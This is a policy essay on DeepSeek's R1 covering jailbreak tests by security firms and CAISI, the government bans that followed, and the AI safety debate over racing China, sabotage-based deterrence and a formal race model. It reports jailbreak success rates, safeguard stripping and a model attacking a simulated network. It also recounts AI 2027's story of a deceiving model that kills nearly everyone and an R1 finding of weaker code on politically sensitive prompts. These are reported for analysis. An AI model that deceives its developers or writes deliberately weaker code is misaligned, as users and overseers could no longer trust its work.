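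The security company CrowdStrike found that R1 may write less secure code when a request includes terms that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. In the tests reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the chance of severe security flaws rose by up to 50% when requests included such terms. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 20% would rise to at most 30%.

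FDD (2025) attributed the flaws to "DeepSeek's inherent biases" rather than poor training data, because the flaws appeared only in the final code and not in the model's reasoning. That pattern is odd, but it does not show that anyone planned the flaws, since training a model to avoid certain subjects could also make it perform worse when they come up.

The data problem concerns DeepSeek's service more than its models. The app sends what users type to servers in China, and the company had already left sensitive user data exposed on the web by the time of AppSOC's tests, HotHardware noted. A downloaded copy of a model sends nothing to DeepSeek. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored AI models, complained that CAISI's report blurred this difference by counting downloads of the models while warning about national security. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he also emphasised that CAISI had found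 no spyware or hidden access in the models.

### A danger from China

Enkrypt AI's announcement began with the stock market fall and Andreessen's "Sputnik moment", and ended with a warning about the arms race between the United States and China. Journalists repeated its figures but made broader claims. The company had compared R1's harmful output only with o1's, but TechRadar's headline was *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots*. BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* went further and concluded from the tests of R1 that "Chinese AI is more likely to generate harmful content".

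*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contains a more serious mistake. It cites Cisco's test but reports that GPT-4o blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%. Those were the rates at which the jailbreaks succeeded, so GPT-4o blocked only 14% and Gemini 36%. The error made the two American models look fairly safe and R1 look like an exception.

Politicians used the government's results in the same way. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a response saying that CAISI's evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that "PRC models are easier to subvert". Members of Congress cited the evaluation when they called for banning DeepSeek from government devices.

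In 2023, people worried about catastrophic risk had asked governments to test whether models would help with weapons or cyberattacks. Such tests continued after R1's release, and officials began citing some of the results as reasons to distrust Chinese products.

Most of the testers had something to gain. Cisco, Enkrypt AI, AppSOC and CrowdStrike sell security products, Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the Trump administration had told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI as part of an effort to keep America ahead. These interests affected which models the testers chose and how they described the results. But DeepSeek's own figures support the finding that R1's safeguards were weak. CAISI also looked for flaws in American products. OpenAI, which worked with CAISI, says the center found two serious vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

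### Nationality, open weights or low spending?

Tests of other models suggest that Chinese origin did not cause the weakness. The plainest evidence is the 96% result in Cisco's test for Llama, an American model. In DeepSeek's tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o. *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models*, by the security vendor Protect AI, rated R1 high risk, another Qwen model medium risk, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic low risk.

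Results from 2026 also varied among Chinese developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests even under a public jailbreak, and that no publicly available attack hijacked it. But the model never refused when CAISI assigned it to build software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI again left the American companies' filters on and added none to the Chinese models.

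Open weights explain part of the pattern. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and answers and fix weaknesses as people find them. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't do either for those copies, and users can undo the model's training to refuse requests. This applies to Meta's models as well as DeepSeek's.

The best American comparison would be gpt-oss, since CAISI included it in the 2025 evaluation, but NIST's summary does not give it a separate safety score. Hartford calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but offers no figures. Cisco later found that the larger gpt-oss model resisted single attempts fairly well, and that attacks spread over several messages remained the main threat. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), another Cisco report, found that leading closed models also failed under repeated attempts. Counting these attempts changed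 how the models ranked, which makes Cisco's simple ranking from January 2025 look less reliable.

Jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. Both are open-weight models that DeepSeek built on the same base, so the difference must come from the later training, not from openness. DeepSeek trained R1 for safety using 106,000 labelled examples, but it rewarded helpful and harmless answers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round. Hartford thinks DeepSeek spent less on safety than American companies did.

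The most likely explanation seems to be that DeepSeek gives safety low priority, though it has not published what it spends on it. If the company cared more about jailbreaks, it would probably have tested V4 against one already circulating for V3.2. Others in China seem to have found the problem fixable. Ticong reported that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

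### Why origin might still matter

Weak safeguards in a model can be a legitimate security concern even if the Chinese government did not intend them, because a business's agent could still give away its customers' login codes. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

A developer's nationality also affects what governments can do about flaws in its models. The American government can work with OpenAI to fix a flaw, or pass a law that every American developer must follow. It has little influence over DeepSeek, while the Chinese authorities have already screened the company's investors and restricted its employees' travel. They could also order DeepSeek to change a model in ways that users abroad would struggle to detect. Hartford suggests monitoring a downloaded model's network traffic to check that it sends nothing out, but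 this would not reveal the kind of faulty code that CrowdStrike found.

The argument has become stronger as the models have improved. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no active defenders, and the best American models were more capable. Still, Moonshot was about to let anyone download a model that could sometimes break into a weakly defended network by itself.

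These are good reasons to be careful about using Chinese models in sensitive work, but they do not justify treating weak safeguards as a Chinese problem. A criminal can misuse a downloaded American model just as easily, and the victims could be in any country, including China. Banning DeepSeek from government computers protects the data on them, but it does not stop anyone else from using R1 to plan an attack.

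## Government bans on DeepSeek

On 30 January 2025, ten days after R1's release, Italy's data protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Over the next two weeks, Taiwan, Australia, South Korea and several American states restricted DeepSeek too. Most of these rules covered only government devices.

| Date | Who acted | Scope | Legal basis | Stated reason | Status in late 2026 |
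| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | US Navy | Navy personnel | Internal instruction | "Security and ethical concerns" | No repeal known |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection regulator | All users in Italy | EU data protection law | Poor privacy information, data stored in China | No repeal known |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas | State-issued devices | Governor's order | Data harvesting for the Chinese Communist Party | No repeal known |
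| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity rules for public bodies | Data leaking abroad | No repeal known |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Federal government devices and systems | Protective Security Policy Framework | Data collection, foreign government influence | In force |
| February 2025 | South Korean ministries | Government computers | Ministries' own security rules | Data collection, possible leaks | No repeal known |
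| 10 February 2025 | New York | State devices and networks | Governor's directive | Surveillance, data harvesting, censorship | No repeal known |
| 11 February 2025 | Virginia | State devices and networks | Governor's executive order | Data reaching the Chinese government | No repeal known |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy regulator | New downloads from app stores | Recommendation under privacy law, which DeepSeek accepted | User data passing to other companies | Lifted 28 April 2025 |
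| 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Request that Apple and Google remove the app in Germany | EU Digital Services Act | Unlawful transfer of data to China | Request only, no removal known |
| 9 July 2025 | Czech Republic | Public administration | Government decision after an official cybersecurity warning | Chinese state access to data | No repeal known |
| 24 July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Federal civilian agencies | Supply chain security law of 2018 | Data reaching China, insecure app, possible malware | In force |

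None of these twelve authorities gave catastrophic risk as a reason. Eleven cited concerns about data, usually that the Chinese government might get hold of it. The twelfth, the Navy, cited only unspecified "security and ethical concerns". New York also cited censorship, and DHS also cited malware.

Officials may have had other reasons that they did not publish, and the laws they used limited what they could cite. A privacy regulator cannot ban a chatbot because it might help someone build a weapon, and rules about government devices exist to protect government information. In early 2025 few governments, if any, had a law in force that let them withdraw a general-purpose AI model because it was too dangerous. Still, officials seem to have thought of DeepSeek more as a Chinese supplier than as an AI developer. The Western Australian government told its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products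 and said this position did not apply to other AI products (WA Government, 2025).

### Italy's privacy order

On 28 January, the Italian regulator, known as the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek's service. Its questions, listed in the Garante's *IA* (2025), included what personal data the companies collected, where they got it, what they used it for and whether they kept it on servers in China.

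DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and it argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order itself, addresses that argument first. GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante's staff confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that the website still worked for anyone already registered. DeepSeek was therefore serving people in Italy, whatever its plans, and had to obey GDPR.

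Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, determined that GDPR applied to DeepSeek and found several breaches. DeepSeek had not properly answered the regulator's questions. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of people's data. It stored the data in China without the safeguards GDPR requires, and it had not appointed a representative in the EU. The Garante ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and opened a fuller investigation.

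A company that ignores such an order risks fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to impose on a firm with no presence in Europe. Italians reported that the website and already installed copies of the app still worked after the order.

DeepSeek could have corrected most of these faults. The Garante had blocked ChatGPT on similar grounds in March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. South Korea's privacy regulator likewise let downloads of DeepSeek resume in April 2025 after the company revised its privacy policy, even though the regulator had just found that DeepSeek had sent the data of more than a million South Koreans abroad without their consent.

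### Australia's security direction

On 4 February 2025, Stephanie Foster, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal agencies to find and remove DeepSeek's products, starting the next day. She acted under the Protective Security Policy Framework, a set of rules for federal bodies that lets the head of the department order agencies to deal with a security risk. The government did not need to show that DeepSeek had broken any law. Foster wrote that she had considered "threat and risk analysis" and that the products posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to Dawn's *Australia bans DeepSeek AI on govt devices* (2025).

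HRCareer's *DeepSeek sees government bans* reported that Foster was concerned about how much data DeepSeek collected and whether a foreign government could influence the company. The Australian security company CyberCX had published a similar view the week before. InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* quotes CyberCX as calling it "almost certain" that the Chinese government could direct and control DeepSeek, its models and its users' data. That judgment is about Chinese law and politics and doesn't depend on evidence that DeepSeek had handed anything over.

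Agencies doing national security or regulatory work can apply for an exemption. Departments and most agencies must comply with the framework, while government-owned companies need only treat it as good practice, according to Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025).

Australia had issued a similar direction on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in April 2023, and it issued another on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, 17 days after the one on DeepSeek. The Australian Department of Home Affairs lists all three on its page *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. Australia objected to the Chinese government's power over DeepSeek, so a better privacy policy would not have helped the company.

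### The app and the model

The worries about data apply to DeepSeek's app and website, not to downloaded copies of its models. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both running copies of R1 in their own data centres and offering them to businesses.

Restricting an app is also very different from restricting a model. A government can ask Apple and Google to remove an app, or tell internet providers to block a website. A model is a set of files that people can copy, rename and build into other products, so a government that wants to restrict it has to tell people what software they may run on their own machines.

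Some governments restricted only DeepSeek's service. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, which applies Australia's ban in that state, exempts open-source models if the whole codebase is open to inspection and an agency runs the model on its own system with suitable precautions. The Czech cybersecurity agency made a similar exception for local copies that cannot contact DeepSeek's servers. Inspecting the code gives limited assurance, though, because a model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of trained numbers, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

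DHS went much further in 2026. Its order covers DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Most of the risks DHS described come from DeepSeek's Chinese servers or flaws in its iPhone app. DHS's only argument against the models themselves was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", though CAISI had found no spyware in them the year before.

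The wider ban will also be difficult to enforce. Agencies may struggle to work out which of their suppliers' products contain a DeepSeek model (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek freely (The Korea Times, 2026, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*).

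### The select committee's investigation

In a report published on 16 April 2025, the House select committee on China called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It accused the company of spying on Americans, censoring its answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. The evidence was stronger for some of these charges than for others.

On spying, the committee stated in its summary that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military company. It based this on links to China Mobile that Feroot, a security firm, had found in the code of DeepSeek's login page. Further on, the committee admitted that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". DeepSeek does confirm in its own privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. On censorship, the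 committee cited a finding that the chatbot altered or suppressed 85% of its answers on politically sensitive subjects.

The charge of copying rested mostly on what American companies had told the committee. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's employees had got around its protections to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee published no account records to support this, but if it is true, hiding o1's full reasoning from users protected it less than OpenAI had hoped. In September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, three American security agencies made the broader accusation that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The committee relied on SemiAnalysis's estimates of the chips DeepSeek owned.

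CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that the committee wanted tighter export controls and wanted the government to prepare in case they failed. The committee also recommended banning Chinese models from government devices.

Two of the committee's other recommendations came from the debate about catastrophic risk. One was to let export rules define AI models by what they can do, for example "capable of assisting in the creation of weapons". The other was to have security agencies monitor Chinese progress towards AGI. In 2023 people had raised both subjects as reasons to test and regulate American developers, but the committee used them to argue for restricting and watching Chinese ones, making concerns about catastrophic risk part of the case for competing with China.

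### Three bills and their fate

Members of Congress had begun writing bills before the committee reported. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the most drastic on 29 January 2025, two days after Nvidia's shares fell. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, and most joint research and investment. Critics noted that downloading a DeepSeek model might count as an illegal import, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill was the only one of the three that would have restricted private citizens' use of the model, and it made little progress.

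In February, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It was modeled on the 2022 law banning TikTok from federal devices.

The third bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, came in June. It would require the government to keep a list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and stop federal agencies from using them, with some exemptions. On the day the bill was introduced, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the select committee, opened a hearing by declaring "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre, according to Cheddar's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*.

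In October 2026, Moolenaar was still describing the No Adversarial AI Act as something Congress might pass, and there is no sign that either of the other two bills became law. The bills' supporters got part of what they wanted by other means. A law passed in December 2025 targeted DeepSeek in national security systems used for intelligence work, and the DHS order then covered the civilian agencies. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 already allowed DHS to exclude risky suppliers, so the order did not need a new law. DHS signed it 18 months after R1's release and published it three months later.

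In *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), published by the House Select Committee on China, Moolenaar praised the order as a "commonsense AI guardrail". The term "guardrail" usually refers to a limit on what an AI system may do, but Moolenaar used it for a ban on one company's products.

### American companies and Chinese models

By 2026 Congress was more worried about Chinese models inside American products than about DeepSeek's app. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, began a joint investigation in April. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) lists developers including Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The two chairmen published their findings on 20 November.

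Their three case studies were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The models run on computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

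The main reason for the 2025 bans therefore hardly applies to Airbnb. The chairmen made a different argument in their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), comparing Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expected Chinese developers to raise prices or tighten licences once companies depended on their models.

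The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. The chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because people can rename it and pass it on. But they also wrote that replacing a model could take "months of work", while replacing Huawei's equipment took years. A company that has already downloaded a model can usually keep using that version even if the developer changes the terms for the next one. The company would gradually fall behind its competitors, but that is more a commercial problem than a security one.

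The chairmen's warning about hacking was closer to what people had feared in 2023, because it concerned harms that a model's abilities could cause regardless of where its users' data was stored. They reported that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. They also described break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

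The chairmen's remedies were mostly about competing with China. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring companies to list the models inside their products, and starting an American open-weight initiative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

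An American alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese companies but do little to prevent hacking. The chairmen warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars, and the same would be true of the American open-weight models they wanted.

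## How AI safety advocates answered the race argument

People who worried about catastrophic risk disagreed about how to respond when politicians talked about beating China. Some wanted the United States to get far enough ahead that it could slow down before the most dangerous stage. Others wanted the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any country's attempt to build superintelligence alone. A third group thought racing was more dangerous than losing.

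When the International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, Yoshua Bengio said that DeepSeek's progress meant a closer race and less attention to safety. AI safety advocates could all accept this. If a close race is the danger, a country can try either to widen the gap or to stop competing.

### Buying time with a lead

Dario Amodei published his response to R1, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the same day. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. He wrote that American companies would certainly have those chips, but that China's access to them would depend on how well the United States enforced its export controls.

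Amodei argued that if China got the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might then pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might make their temporary lead last by using it to build still better AI. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips didn't change his mind about export controls, because he thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would struggle to hide a hundred billion.

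The essay's argument was about military power. It doesn't mention the danger that people might lose control of AI, or suggest that a lead would give them time to prevent it. Amodei made that case a week later, in his interview with Schneider. He argued that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe and still be in front, but if the two countries were level, neither could pause without falling behind.

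He also said he preferred export controls to building faster because a country that speeds up has less time to be careful, while holding back its rival widens the gap without reducing that time. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

In April, Amodei applied the idea to interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He thought researchers would probably have a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but that very powerful AI might arrive in two. He argued that export controls could give researchers a "security buffer" of a year or two. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, which would make a slowdown practically impossible. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024, writing that America could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

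### Deterrence by sabotage

Three people who had been on different sides of the debate published a different plan in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Eric Schmidt had chaired the national commission that called for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

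Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country about to build superintelligence threatens every other country, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system and they may all die if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it finishes. They could spy on it, secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The threat of such attacks would deter any country from trying, an arrangement the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

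In "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted that America and China are rivals but argued that neither should try for a decisive win. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier, because China would notice it and respond. They also rejected leaving AI developers unrestricted, and doubted that countries could enforce a moratorium. They feared that officials who considered losing to a rival unacceptable might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control".

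Deterrence works only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence and can stop it in time. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung questioned both conditions in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, because AI is harder to count than missiles and cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. They found it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. But they thought either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

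In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) had replied to earlier critics that no superpower would do nothing while a rival made its AI lead insurmountable. They argued that threats of sabotage were therefore likely whether or not anyone recommended them, and that the useful work was to make the standoff more stable. If they are right, Amodei's plan gives China a stronger reason to attack as it becomes clearer that America is about to turn its lead into lasting dominance.

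### Rejecting the race

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had rejected Amodei's strategy in October 2024, before R1 existed. His essay replying to "Machines of Loving Grace" called the contest to build AGI a suicide race. He argued that it makes little difference which country builds AGI first, because nobody knows how to control it. He wanted each government to set safety standards for its own companies, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and to encourage useful AI tools that fall short of AGI. China's leaders would have their own reason to do this, he argued, because they don't want to lose control either. His argument doesn't depend on which country is ahead, so R1 did not weaken it.

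*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, presents the same fear as a story. Staff at a fictional American company find signs that their best model is deceiving them, while a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only months behind. In the ending named "Race", the Americans carry on because they are afraid of losing, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In "Slowdown", they pause, switch to systems they can understand better, and still finish ahead.

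Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction". A story can't show what would happen, but this one illustrates an assumption in the debate, that slowing down safely requires a lead. In its "Slowdown" ending, the Americans survive because they have a lead and are willing to use it up. People can therefore cite *AI 2027* both against racing and for staying ahead.

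Rendall and colleagues make the fullest academic case against racing, and they describe three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, perhaps over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made, or because each side misjudged which was stronger. And either country might lose control of the AI it built, because a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation harder.

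AI safety advocates recommend sharing safety methods, even with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The comparison is reasonable but incomplete, because a method for getting AI to do what its owner wants may also make it more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

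### Did Americans invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, went further after R1. In his chapter "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the race to AGI was between American companies, which were using China as the excuse.

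Transformer reports some evidence for this view. The Chinese government had made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him, so the agreement among these sources is weaker support than it looks. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a separate literature review by He and Heeks, puts more of the responsibility on officials and policy commentators.

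The critics are persuasive about who promoted the story that China is racing to AGI, and about the Chinese government's public aims. But people can promote a true story for selfish reasons, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek can race to AGI without orders from Beijing. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the story may come true, because China could start racing if it believes America already is.

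### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published in a journal three years later, presents a model that can be used to test whether a lead improves safety. The model draws each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's caution.

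A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of caution that is best for itself, given what the others are doing.

The table shows how the risk changes under the paper's formulas, with μ set to 1 so that skill and caution vary over the same range.

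| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk throughout the table, but in the paper's model extra teams can reduce it when winning depends much more on skill than on cutting corners and teams know only their own skill. The winner is then more likely to be a skilled team that had no need to take that risk. A higher μ, meaning that skill matters more, always makes the race safer because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

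In an earlier model of AI races, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak or that a rival is close has a reason to take risks. A later model, in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this result. Teams that learn about each other compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut corners if they find they are close. R1 showed Americans that DeepSeek was close. That news alone could have made the race more dangerous, even if DeepSeek had been just as close a month earlier.

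### Nine months against three

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is more skilled than the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by more than Δ. If it just manages this, its chance of a safe win is about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's caution. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worth the risk only when *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore be as cautious as Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1, without making that risk worthwhile for the second team.

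The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that a 12-month lead equals one unit of skill, which simplifies the arithmetic but has no evidence behind it.

| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine months | 25% | 0% |
| Six months | 50% | 0% |
| Three months | 75% | 50% |

At an enmity of 1, a nine-month lead allows caution of 0.75 and a three-month lead only 0.25. The model therefore supports Amodei on the main point, that a longer lead makes disaster less likely, other things being equal.

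But if chip controls lengthen America's lead from three months to six, and China resents them so much that enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster stays at 50%. The follower's enmity is mainly what matters here, because the follower decides whether to gamble. Any assessment of a policy meant to gain time therefore has to consider, in part, how much more it makes China dread an American victory.

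### Would the leader spend its lead?

In the model, the leader always uses its whole advantage for caution, because extra speed would gain it nothing. Amodei proposed using a quarter of the lead, or six months out of 24. At that rate, a nine-month lead would allow a little over two months of safety work, and a three-month lead about three weeks. The real gap has been much nearer to nine months than to two years. Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and the US government's testers estimated in 2026 that V4 was about eight months behind.

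The lead in the model is the gap between the first team and the second, wherever the second is based. If one American company is a month ahead of another, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster in the illustration is 92%, however far behind China may be. Companies probably don't think a rival's success would be that bad, but their investors want them to win.

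Amodei told Schneider that Western companies could solve this problem because governments can bring them all under one law. No government has that authority over both America and China. But he also said the usual objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead, was "absolutely correct". The two statements are consistent only if export controls first give America a lead over China and Congress then agrees to give up some of that lead to pass safety laws.

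Amodei doubted the second step. In a footnote to the April essay, he wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democracies would slow down, given how much money AI could make. He compared trying to make them slow down to stopping a freight train with a toe, but thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible.

Rendall and colleagues raise the same doubt about the government. Aschenbrenner had assumed that Washington would want a safety regime once it was ahead, but the Trump administration had shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people wanted. They add that an American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. A country with a lead gives up less by pausing, but someone still has to order the pause. The assumption that someone will seems to me the weakest part of the case for buying time.

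### Would controls provoke China?

Participants in war games and theorists have both suggested that chip export controls might raise the risk of war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This is weak evidence because the result depended on the moderator's beliefs.

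*Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues more generally that an effort that looks worthwhile on its own can stop being worthwhile once the rival reacts. Its example is the space race, in which each superpower kept trying to outdo the other. A country that falls behind may also take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that effect in a simplified race, though governments may behave differently.

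This matters more in reality than in the 2013 model, where only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a Chinese developer finished second with an unsafe system, it could still lose control of the system, or someone could use the system to help build a weapon. In that case, export controls might make the leader safer but the follower more dangerous.

One reply is that China had wanted to be self-reliant in AI since at least 2017, five years before the main chip controls could have provoked it. Amodei expected the US and Chinese governments to race by default. He also wrote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI. That seems unlikely to reassure Beijing, since in the same essay he hoped for a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for America and its allies.

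### Would refusing to race let China win?

Aschenbrenner thought an international treaty would fail. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he wrote that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see its military value. Each would know that being a few months behind could mean staying behind forever, so an agreement would be "extremely unstable". Amodei thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that this was worth having. But he told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to find evidence strong enough to convince both superpowers.

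Much of this disagreement is about how bad it would be for the other side to win, as the payoffs in the 2013 model show. If a rival's AI has an 80% chance of being safe and enmity is 0.5, letting the rival win is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Racing is then worthwhile only if a team's own hurried AI has more than a 40% chance of being safe. If enmity is 1, letting the rival win is worth nothing, so racing is worthwhile if the team's own AI has any chance of being safe. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about racing if one fears Chinese dominance more.

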